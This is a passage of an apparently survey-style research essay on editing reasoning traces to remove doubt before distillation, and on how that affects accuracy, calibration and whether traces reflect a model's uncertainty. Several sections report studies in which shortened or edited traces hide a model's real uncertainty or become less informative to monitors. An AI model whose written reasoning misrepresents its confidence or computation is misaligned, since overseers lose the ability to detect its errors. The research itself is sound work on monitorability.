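$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{brief}} - z_{\text{verbose}})$$

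At the default strength $\alpha = 5$ and the sampling temperature of 0.6, small differences have a large effect. If the small model gives "But" a probability of 10% in the thorough reading and 8% in the brief one, the method multiplies the word's weight in the large model by $0.8^{5/0.6}$, or about 0.16.

Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the method removed 31% of the reasoning tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. In runs that ended with the correct answer, 65% to 89% of the removed tokens came after that answer first appeared. The small model's two readings differ most after that point, because the brief one predicts that the trace will end and the thorough one predicts another check.

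The words that express doubt did not become rarer. On AIME 2025, "Wait" rose from 3.2 to 3.6 per 1,000 tokens. Luo and Chen also tried banning "wait", "but", "maybe" and 14 other words, which lowered the score on the same benchmark by 14.4 points. In one problem, their own method kept a useful check that let the model recover a solution it had wrongly excluded. But stronger steering reduced accuracy on AIME 2025. Doubling the strength lowered it by 7.8 points, and replacing the small model with a somewhat larger one, which removed 58% of the tokens, lowered it by 22.2.

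### Attention self-distillation

Doubt and accuracy can also move in opposite directions during self-distillation. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) adds the teacher's attention as a training target alongside the usual next-token predictions. Attention here means how much weight the teacher gives to each earlier token when predicting the next one.

The teacher also attends to the solution, which isn't in the student's input, so the method drops that attention and rescales the rest to total 100%. If the teacher puts 60% of its attention on the solution, 30% on one earlier line and 10% on another, the student's targets for those two lines are 75% and 25%.

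Across three sizes of Qwen3, self-distillation with the added attention target gave the best average accuracy on four sets of competition problems. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8% before training, 42.4% after ordinary self-distillation and 50.8% with the attention target. Its use of doubt markers rose by 70.9% with the ordinary method and by 4.4% with the attention target. The model used "wait" half as often with the target as without it, but used "check" more than twice as often.

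Neither method reduced doubt compared with the untrained model. The experiment shows that a large increase in doubt can accompany lower accuracy, but it doesn't test removing the doubt a model already had. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, usually found that doubt fell when the teacher saw the solution. One possible reason for the difference is that Arib and colleagues switched on the long reasoning mode for the teacher but not for the student, so the student may have been learning to write in that mode.

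### Position, function or breadth

These results seem to conflict with the losses in Kim and colleagues' experiments. One explanation is that doubt may be useful before the model reaches an answer and wasteful afterwards. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every place where eight reasoning models stated a possible answer in their traces on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of the passages after the first answer only confirmed the previous answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. These passages took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

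Yet the same passages were useful as training data. Kang and colleagues cut traces at the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two students on each version with the same total number of tokens. Cutting at the sixth answer gave 4.05 points more than cutting at the first, even though that set covered only half as many problems. Nearly all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. They suggest that the later passages help a student by showing other ways to solve the problem, even if those passages correct nothing.

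This suggests that position isn't the full explanation, and it seems to contradict the result of He and colleagues. The results may differ because the cuts were made at different points. Their editor cut only after the answer had enough support, while cutting at the first stated answer can remove even the first check. Position also can't explain why filtering out branching traces helps, because much of that branching happens before any answer.

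Another explanation is that the effect of cutting a passage depends on its function. A passage that tests a step in a new way could change the answer, while one that repeats an earlier check can't. Liu and colleagues built this distinction into their editing prompts. The explanation fits the branching study, where the better teacher kept its checks but left fewer ideas undeveloped. It also fits the results of Luo and Chen, whose method shortened repeated checking without removing the words that introduce it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) similarly describes most reflection after an answer as shallow self-monitoring. In its experiments, prompting for richer reflection fixed 69.3% of the cases in which models had previously failed to correct themselves.

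In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that removing self-checking from training traces can improve a model. They used a model to separate reasoning steps from verification steps, then fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on the edited traces. Deleting all verification steps raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 62.9% for the Llama version and from 57.0% to 63.0% for the Qwen version. Deleting all reasoning steps instead lowered it to 38.1% and 41.5%, respectively.

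Both students probably kept checking their work after training on traces with every check deleted. They had already learned to check from R1's traces, and their responses became only 6% and 10% shorter. This may explain why the deletion didn't hurt them, even if checks that can change the answer are valuable training data. The results are also noisy. About half of each gain comes from the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and deleting only some of the checks made the Llama version slightly worse than deleting none.

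Task breadth, the explanation that Kim and colleagues drew from their task coverage experiment, has the least support in the data. If doubt matters more with more varied problems, cutting it should do the most harm in broad training. The branching study used about 500,000 problems and tested on separate competitions, and filtering still helped, by up to 5.5 points on one of the hardest benchmarks. But none of these studies varied the breadth of training while keeping the cut the same, so breadth could still affect how much doubt can be cut without harming the student model.

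The explanation based on function therefore fits the most results, and the position of doubt in a trace is a useful but imperfect guide to its function. The amount of doubt removed probably also matters. Showing the teacher a full solution led to the largest losses, and it removes far more doubt than a filter that drops the tenth of traces with the most branching. A developer could reasonably cut repeated checks and undeveloped ideas, but these gains are no reason to expect that removing all doubt would work even better.

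### Accuracy gains and false confidence

None of these studies measured calibration. He and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer through each trace and found that it fell during the text their editor removed. But a separate model supplied those probabilities, so they don't show how confident the student was in its own answers.

The closest measure comes from the prompting experiment by Peng and colleagues, which also used questions with a missing premise. With their prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B identified the gap in 79.6% of altered GSM8K questions, up from 38.1%. Its accuracy on complete questions didn't fall, so it wasn't simply declining more questions of every kind. A model can evidently do less repeated checking and still decline more often when a premise is missing. But the prompt included an explicit instruction to look for missing information, which a student model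 trained on shortened traces would not have.

Without confidence scores, we can't tell from the accuracy gains whether the students became more or less overconfident. Arib and colleagues' counts of doubt markers suggest that doubt can become less informative as accuracy improves. Wrong answers contained 24% more doubt markers per token than right ones after ordinary self-distillation, compared with 13% more when attention was added.

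On the driving problem, the model trained on complete traces got 315, found a conflicting result and never gave a final answer. A model trained to stop at its first conclusion could make the same mistake and answer 315. An accuracy score would count both responses as wrong, but only the second would look like a confident answer to the user.

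## Whether cleaned traces still reflect what the model is unsure of

Editing a trace raises the question of whether it still faithfully records how the teacher reached its answer. A separate question is whether a student trained on edited traces writes traces that reflect its own uncertainty.

### The teacher's record and the student's

The compressed version of the counting example is mathematically sound, but it misrepresents what the teacher did because it omits the wrong total of 53 and its correction. Any edit that deletes a real correction misrepresents the teacher's work in this way. Deleting a repeated check of a correct number distorts the record much less.

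The student is a different model and works out its own answers. If it has learned to subtract the overlap straight away, the compressed trace describes its process well, even though it misdescribes the teacher's. A student trained on the unedited trace may learn to write 53 and then "Wait" as a routine, without being unsure at that point. Its traces would then show doubt that it didn't have, even though it was trained on an accurate record of the teacher's process.

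Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, showed that training a model on valid traces doesn't guarantee that it will write valid ones. They trained small models from scratch on valid traces for synthetic school problems, for which a program can check every step. On the hardest test problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of format and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Other models, trained on traces from unrelated problems, still correctly answered 82% of problems of lengths seen in training (mostly the shorter ones) without ever writing a valid trace. The experiment tests whether a trace is a valid derivation, not whether it reflects the model's computation, and it doesn't involve doubt.

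In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model only on Classical Chinese. By the model's predictions, descriptions of invented historical events were 2.4 times as surprising as descriptions of real ones, so it did distinguish the two internally. Yet it expressed uncertainty more often on familiar kinds of questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). In the training texts, officials often declare that "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer, and the model seems to have copied this convention. Chen and colleagues call the difference in hedging suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. But if hedging follows the conventions of the training text, a student model trained on traces without doubt could write without doubt whatever its internal state.

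### Three possible results

When a student model hedges less after training on edited traces, it may have less doubt. It may also have the same doubt but not write it, or express it in words that nobody counted. Three measures could help distinguish these cases: the student's stated confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers, and a probe that predicts whether an answer is right.

| Result | Stated confidence | Agreement among repeated answers | Probe |
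|---|---|---|---|
| Less doubt, because the student is more accurate | Higher, with good reason | Higher, mostly on right answers | Predicts more right answers |
| Less doubt, with no gain in accuracy | Higher | Higher, including on wrong answers | Probably separates right from wrong less well |
| Same doubt, not written | Unchanged, or higher if it follows the tone | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Same doubt, in other words | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

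A researcher can tell the last two rows apart only from the text, and would need a judge to read whole traces instead of counting words. Rewording is plausible, since models sometimes found other ways to express doubt when Kim and colleagues blocked the usual markers. Nobody seems to have run all three tests on a student trained on doubt-free traces. The student in the rare-disease study, which hedged half as often as its counterpart and was still wrong in four cases out of five, could fit any row except the first.

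Each test can also mislead. Repeated answers may agree because training has made the model's text less varied, not because the model has learned more. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that instruction tuning concentrated the output of nearly every model tested. Tone can change while the answers stay the same. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to add hedges such as "possibly" in proportion to how much their repeated answers disagreed, using a method meant to leave the answers themselves unchanged. Training can presumably remove hedges in the same way, so a model could plausibly remain unsure without expressing it in its text.

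Probes can detect uncertainty that a model doesn't state. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained one on Qwen3-14B's activations at the point between the trace and the answer. On TriviaQA, the probe's expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On a second set of factual questions, which the probe had not been trained on, the errors were 0.014 and 0.529. In one trace, the model wrote that it was "not 100% sure" that York was the first British city to be European City of Culture (the right answer was Glasgow). It then stated 85% confidence, while the probe gave 66.5%.

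The probe is mainly good at recognizing questions the model can't answer. Among several answers to the same question, it ranked right ones above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.650. A researcher would also have to fit a new probe to each student model, because fine-tuning can change the activations that the old probe uses.

After a model is trained to reason more briefly, its traces may not show how unsure it is. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to shorten the traces of three models. One test was to predict from medical records whether a patient had diabetes. Before this training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training,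 it answered yes in about half of the samples for patients with a prediabetic level, but its traces still presented that level as the main risk factor. Someone reading a single trace would see what looked like a settled rule and could not tell that the model's answers for these patients were split almost evenly.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues' broader results are mixed, and their study didn't edit traces or count hedges. They measured faithfulness by how much a trace helps other models predict the same model's answers to related questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the answers became less consistent. But one method cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and made them slightly more useful for prediction. The shortened traces mostly still revealed when a user's opinion or a misleading hint had swayed the answer. Damage of this kind may also be reversible. In *Monitorability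 Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) further trained three models whose traces had become less informative about their behavior, and this restored most or all of what a monitor had lost.

### Comparing the wording with internal confidence

The measure developed by Gani and colleagues shows how well a trace's wording matches the model's internal confidence. With $D(s_i)$ for the judge model's decisiveness score at step $s_i$ and $C(s_i)$ for the internal confidence there, the faithfulness of the step is

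$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

so a step that sounds 90% sure and has an internal confidence of 60% scores 0.7. They average this over the steps of a trace and then over traces, weighted so that the whole range of confidence the model uses counts. They do this separately for internal confidence estimated from hidden states, token probabilities and resampled steps.

The tests covered seven models on questions in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning. Average scores under the three estimates were 0.77, 0.78 and 0.66 for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67 for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. Prompts that asked models to express their confidence faithfully improved accuracy but left these scores almost unchanged.

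On the graduate-level questions, the distilled model's average decisiveness (0.741) nearly matched its average hidden-state confidence (0.753). But its faithfulness score was only 0.762, which implies a typical gap of about 0.24 between the two. The model must have been too assertive at some steps and too hesitant at others, so adding or removing the same amount of hedging everywhere would not correct the mismatch.

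Removing doubt could even raise the score. On the same questions, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B rarely hedged and scored 0.884. After fine-tuning on R1's hesitant traces, which changed its wording far more than its internal confidence, it scored 0.642. If an editor had deleted the hesitation first, the wording would probably have stayed closer to that confidence. But the text would be no better as a guide to errors, because the measure compares wording with internal confidence and not with correctness. On Humanity's Last Exam, the distilled model had an average hidden-state confidence of 0.714 and got 6.3% of the answers right. (Confidence in single steps doesn't have to equal confidence in the final answer, but this is a large gap.)

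Hesitant traces can also end in answers the model treats as nearly certain. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each trace, they added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability of the option the model chose. A distilled Qwen model, whose traces contained "perhaps" more than 90,000 times, got 62.7% of the questions right, with an expected calibration error of 0.334. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 96%. Its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.502, where 0.5 is chance.

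We should expect part of this from the method, because once a trace has settled on option B, the letter after "the answer is" is easy to predict, however weak the reasoning was. The uncertainty that remained visible was in the text before the conclusion, which a trace editor would clean.

Ozaki and colleagues also argue that particular phrases cause overconfidence. In their regression, phrases such as "options hmm" were associated with higher confidence and "really stuck" with lower. Telling models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in six of the seven models, but telling them to use those phrases also lowered it in five. Opposite instructions are unlikely to have both worked by changing the use of these phrases, so the evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence is weak.

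### What doubt does after an inserted error

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, changed models' traces partway through and let them continue. They chose problems that all nine of their models could solve, cut each trace at one of five points, and made one of seven changes. These included adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. A classifier then labeled each of the next 20 sentences as doubtful or not.

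In untouched traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after an inserted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in continuations that reached the right answer. So expressed doubt in these models responds to what is in the trace and isn't merely a habit of style.

But random characters and the Wikipedia text also strongly triggered doubt. When the researchers inserted a correct step written by another model, one model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. Doubt in these traces seems to mark text the model didn't expect, such as a mistake.

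In one of the seven changes, which closely resembles trace editing, a second model paraphrased the reasoning up to the cut while keeping its content. Only 6.8% of the paraphrased sentences expressed doubt. When the original model took over, it expressed doubt in 7.6% of its sentences, half its usual rate. Its weights and the problem had not changed, so the drop came from the paraphrased text. Accuracy stayed high but fell more consistently than after any other change. The reasoning became shorter in seven of the nine models.

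Von Recum and colleagues didn't measure the model's internal confidence, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the model still had its usual doubt and didn't write it, or whether the polished text made it surer. The experiment also involved no training, but a student trained on edited traces would write in this style itself, so it would always be continuing text of this kind.

### Raw traces are imperfect records too

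A defender of editing can object that the original traces were never reliable records of the model's reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues note earlier findings that models' written reasoning can leave out influences that changed the answer. More recent studies find that models often keep deliberating in writing after they have settled on an answer internally.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, followed nine models step by step. They counted a model as committed once its hidden states gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. Internal commitment and the trace matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing but the trace continued. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed accuracy. The 30% threshold is low, but the results were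 similar for thresholds from 10% to 50%.

Some researchers call such text vestigial reasoning, and reinforcement learning could explain it. It rewards whole attempts, so it also reinforces text that didn't help. Suppose a model at first needs a written check to solve a type of problem, and later learns to get the answer without it. The check still appears in successful attempts, and if the reward has no penalty for length, training doesn't discourage it. The model's "Let me double-check" would then be left over from how it once solved such problems. On this view, deleting the phrase removes no accurate information about how the model solves them now.

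Doubt in raw traces does carry some information. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations during the trace. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. But in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90%, only 2.0% of steps were reconsiderations, backtracking or sudden realizations, compared with 4.5% in other traces. These steps didn't consistently coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. Such a step is therefore weak evidence that the model found the question uncertain, and even weaker evidence that its answer was changing at that moment.

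The reply to the objection is that nobody can say exactly how far a raw trace departs from the model's computation, but editing adds a further distortion that we do know about. Removing a real correction makes the trace a less accurate record and makes the model look more certain than it was. Removing every reconsideration would also erase the difference between 2.0% and 4.5%. The reply is weaker for checks that the model wrote after it had settled on its answer. Deleting those may bring the text closer to the computation, as long as the editor can identify them, which usually takes access to the model's activations. Also, only someone who has the original traces can know what the editing changed, and users who read the student's output don't have them.

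### What a reader or monitor loses

Hedges in a final answer are a real but weak sign that the answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, since three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' explanations of how they had labeled classroom discussions. Words such as "might" and "could" were more common when the label was wrong, which helped a classifier detect errors. A monitor that reads a student model's traces would lose this cue if training had removed the hedges.

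Tone also affects how carefully people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one model-written argument about a moral situation, some with planted flaws. A confident tone lowered the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, while trust and agreement with the verdict stayed about the same. The confident versions added words such as "definitely" and "obvious", which goes further than deleting hedges. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of arguments with a contradiction but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. Cutting alternatives and corrections from a trace leaves the kind of gap these readers tended to miss.

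*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how readers use R1's unedited traces. People who had finished high school judged R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. The last column below follows from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
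|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% |
| R1's full trace | 76.0% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full trace led readers to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. This suggests a milder conclusion than theirs, which is that traces persuade readers whether or not the answer is right. Readers accepted wrong answers most often when shown the one-sided argument, the condition closest to a trace edited to keep only what supports the answer. Each condition had only 25 participants, so differences of a few points could be chance.

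A monitor with access to the model can partly make up for the missing doubt by sampling the answer again or training a probe. These methods can suggest that an answer is unreliable, but they don't show a reader which step to check. A well-placed hedge, such as the "Maybe" in the counting example, can point to that step. Without such a hedge, the reader has to check every line with equal care.

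## Curation methods that keep informative doubt

A developer can shorten or clean traces without deleting every hedge and correction. Zeng, Chen and colleagues trained models on pairs of responses in which the better one was also shorter, and He and colleagues cut only what came after the conclusion. Other methods leave more of the doubt in the data and change how the student model learns from it.

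### Learning the correction but not the mistake

Loss masking keeps a mistake in the text but removes it from the training targets, so a student could read the wrong total of 53 in the counting example without learning to write it. In *Model Sees but Does Not Learn* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues used 20,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, 12,000 with a passage of verification and 8,000 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the token $T_{\text{last}}$ where the last verification passage began and inserted "Wait!" there. The loss for each trace is

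$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=t_{\text{start}}}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $t_{\text{start}}$ is $T_{\text{last}}$ for traces with verification and 1 for the others. The student reads the whole trace but learns to predict only the part from "Wait!" onward.

Masking a hedge, unlike deleting it, should barely change the student's tendency to hedge at that point, because the loss excludes the masked words. As expected, the student's next-token predictions early in a trace stayed much less certain after masked training than after ordinary fine-tuning.

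Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, masking raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 78.2% to 83.1% on GSM8K, from 67.8% to 71.3% on MATH and from 52.3% to 58.7% on AMC 2023. Adding "Wait!" during generation gave the student trained with masking another 1.1 to 2.3 points, while the effect on the ordinary student ranged from −0.9 to +0.6 points. However, this test favors the student trained with masking, because it was trained to continue from that exact word.

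The mask can hide corrections as well as mistakes. In the counting example, the last verification passage, "Let me double-check the 6", comes after the real correction. If the mask ended there, the student would learn only to confirm a correct number. This problem is probably common in R1's traces, because Kang and colleagues found that checks after the first answer rarely correct anything. The higher accuracy may therefore have little to do with learning to fix errors. Jang, Lee and colleagues also didn't measure calibration.

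Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, locate errors more precisely. A model solves a logic problem one step at a time, and software translates the premises and conclusion of each step into formal logic. A solver, a program that checks such statements mechanically, then adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the conclusion follows. If a step scores too low, the model goes back and tries again. With $s_k^-$ for a rejected step, $s^+$ for accepted steps and $b$ for a special token that signals backtracking, a training trace has the form

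$$s_1^+,\ \dots,\ s_{k-1}^+,\ s_k^-,\ b,\ s_k^+,\ \dots,\ s_n^+$$

The backtracking token is informative because it appears only after a step that failed the check. The solver works from the premises and the earlier steps, which are also available to the student, so the student can learn when to backtrack.

After fine-tuning on about 6,000 such traces, Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.1% of questions correctly, compared with 56.8% for the original model with the solver's help. As a control, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on data without the backtracking passages, and a larger share of its steps failed the solver's check on every benchmark. This result supports keeping corrections, at least on problems that software can translate into logic.

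The loss in *LogicTrack* covers the whole trace, so the student also learns to write the rejected steps. A developer could mask only those steps, which would avoid the main problem with masking everything before the last check. Neither paper tests this combination, and *LogicTrack* doesn't report calibration either.

### Training confidence separately

A developer can also train stated confidence directly, without changing the wording of the trace. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does this with confidence-supervised fine-tuning (CSFT). The model answers each question ten times, and the percentage of right answers becomes its confidence target. If 6 of 10 answers are right, the target is 60 for every response to that question, including the wrong ones. Training applies the ordinary fine-tuning loss only to the tokens that state the confidence.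 As in CaOPD, the remedy for on-policy distillation, the target is the student's own success rate, not that of a teacher with the solution. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of that rate, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the true rate is 60%.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B this way on about 750 school problems. On GSM8K, its ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and its AUROC rose from 0.506 to 0.813. On the unfamiliar MATH-500, ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178 and AUROC rose from 0.496 to 0.630. A smaller Qwen model also became better calibrated on MATH-500, but its AUROC there hardly changed.

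The traces changed too, even though they weren't training targets. On GSM8K, the Llama model checked its own work in 20% of its responses, up from less than 1.5%, and it wrote the longest responses when its confidence was lowest. Some of these responses contained long, redundant loops.

A single target per question can't teach a model to distinguish its right answers to that question from its wrong ones. CalibSFT, the method proposed in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, therefore combines the success rate $q_x$ on question $x$ with the grade $z_i$ of each response, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

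$$c_i^* = \lambda q_x + (1-\lambda) z_i$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a success rate of 60%, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. The average target is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The grade is privileged information, but it doesn't bias the average upward as a helpful solution does. If the student can't distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones, fine-tuning will lead it to state 0.8 on some and 0.3 on others at random, which is correct on average but unhelpful for any single answer.

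CalibSFT estimates the success rate from 50 responses per question and draws equal numbers of examples for each target value, since 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\left[-\frac{1}{|T_{r,a}|}\sum_{t\in T_{r,a}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\left[-\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

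The first term trains the model on the reasoning and answer tokens $T_{r,a}$, averaged over correct responses only. The second trains it on the confidence tokens $T_c$, averaged over all responses, so the model learns low confidence from wrong responses without learning their reasoning. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a trace of several thousand tokens from outweighing a confidence line of only a few tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two terms have equal weight.

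The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical and eight general benchmarks. They also combined CalibSFT with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, math | ECE, math | AUROC, math | Accuracy, general | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
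| Before training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone reduced ECE on the general benchmarks but made the model slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It also made the model underconfident on easy problems. On GSM8K, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306, and because the model got 94.6% of the answers right, most of that error must be underconfidence. The confidence targets in the training data were spread evenly, so about half were below 0.5, which probably contributed. Reinforcement learning afterwards reduced ECE on GSM8K to 0.028.

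A comparison of losses suggests that developers shouldn't discard wrong responses. Leaving them out raised ECE on the mathematical benchmarks from 0.142 to 0.170, and keeping them but also training on their reasoning raised it to 0.169. Training on the confidence tokens alone lowered accuracy to 43.6%, whereas Jang, Choi and colleagues found that similar training raised accuracy. The models and training settings differ, so it is unclear when a developer can safely leave the reasoning out of the loss.

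### Giving the teacher less of the solution

In self-distillation, a teacher model that sees a complete solution expresses much less doubt. Another approach is therefore to limit what the teacher sees or how closely the student imitates it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews such methods for mathematical reasoning. Its rule is that giving the teacher privileged information helps only if the student could work out that information from what it has at inference time.

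Rubric-based distillation shows the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of a solution. The teacher can then approve several approaches, and the student's reasoning stays varied. But the gains in accuracy are modest, and a rubric written by hand works much better than one written by a model.

Purified OPSD adds another teacher that sees the answer but not the problem. This teacher's predictions must come from the answer and not from reasoning about the problem, so the method removes their contribution from the training signal. The number of doubt markers the student uses then stays stable, but this doesn't show that they still appear in the right places.

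A related method, AR-OPD, uses one teacher that sees only the first half of the solution and another that sees all of it:

$$q = p_{\text{half}} + 0.6\,(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{half}})$$

If the half-informed teacher gives "Maybe" a probability of 10% and the fully informed one gives it 1%, the student's target is 4.6%. According to Robert and Qader, this method reduced the shortcuts that students learned from the solution by more than 20%.

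Token-weighted methods leave the solution in the teacher's prompt but vary how closely the student follows the teacher at each token. In DemoPSD, the student follows the teacher where their predictions are close and not where they are far apart. This should protect words of doubt, since they are among the words on which the two differ most. But the teacher and student probably also disagree where the student is about to make a mistake, so the method may discard some of the most useful guidance.

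Another token-weighted method, Entropy-Aware OPD, changes the loss where the teacher's prediction of the next token is uncertain, so that the student keeps all the continuations to which the teacher assigns substantial probability. This adds only about 4.5% to the computation. But it can't preserve a hedge if the teacher has been given the solution and its predictions are no longer uncertain.

Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest information to give a teacher, because the student can't reconstruct it. They acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this ranking. In self-distillation, giving the teacher the answer alone changed students little, while giving it a full solution lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17%. Kim and colleagues also found that a full solution removed far more doubt than a short write-up. The full solution is therefore probably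 the greater risk for a developer who has a second model rewrite traces. Robert and Qader also judge the methods mainly by accuracy and variety, not calibration.

### Adding a self-assessment to the trace

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives uncertainty a fixed place in the trace. The model restates the problem, lists the facts, makes a plan, works through it and answers. It then briefly reviews how sound its reasoning was and gives a confidence score from 0 to 10. If it changes its approach, it has to explain what was wrong with the previous attempt, so the trace keeps the reason for the correction.

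Qwen3-8B generated the training data by writing these parts in sequence for 10,000 problems. The researchers dropped the traces with wrong answers, which left about 8,000, mostly with high scores. They then lowered some scores, without changing how the traces ranked, to use more of the scale. Because all these traces end in right answers, a low score at this stage doesn't mean that an answer is likely to be wrong.

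Reinforcement learning then connects the score to correctness. One of four equally weighted parts of the reward is

$$r_{\text{conf}} = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the score divided by 10 and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 8 earns 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong.

The plain comparison model was trained on the same amount of data, but its traces lacked the extra sections and it was rewarded only for right answers. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter ReFIne model had an AUROC of 0.713 and an ECE of 0.032, compared with 0.511 and 0.105 for the plain model. On GPQA's graduate-level questions, ReFIne was better calibrated (an ECE of 0.196 against 0.318) but had a lower AUROC (0.679 against 0.718). However, the plain model gave a confidence score for only 28.7% of the GPQA questions, and the comparison leaves out responses without one.

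The plain model's ECE of 0.708 on GSM8K is suspicious. Models of this kind solve most GSM8K problems, so its ECE could be that high only if it stated very low confidence. It may have answered on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make ReFIne look better than it is.

A final self-assessment also depends on the text before it. If a developer cut the hedges and corrections from traces before adding a self-assessment, the traces would show fewer weak points to assess.

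### Why generic hedges don't help

A developer might try to restore doubt by inserting phrases such as "I may be wrong" throughout the training data. Suppose a share $a$ of right traces and a share $b$ of wrong traces contain a hedge. For a reader who judges only by whether there is a hedge,

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{b-a}{2}$$

Random hedges weaken the signal that a teacher's own hedges give about which traces are wrong. In the earlier example of 100 traces, the teacher hedged in 20% of its right traces and 70% of its wrong ones, which gave an AUROC of 0.75. If an editor deletes these hedges and inserts new ones in a random 40% of all traces, $a$ and $b$ are both about 40% and the AUROC drops to about 0.5. If the editor keeps the original hedges and adds new ones to a random half of the remaining traces, the shares become about 60% for right traces and 85% for wrong ones, and the AUROC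 drops to about 0.625.

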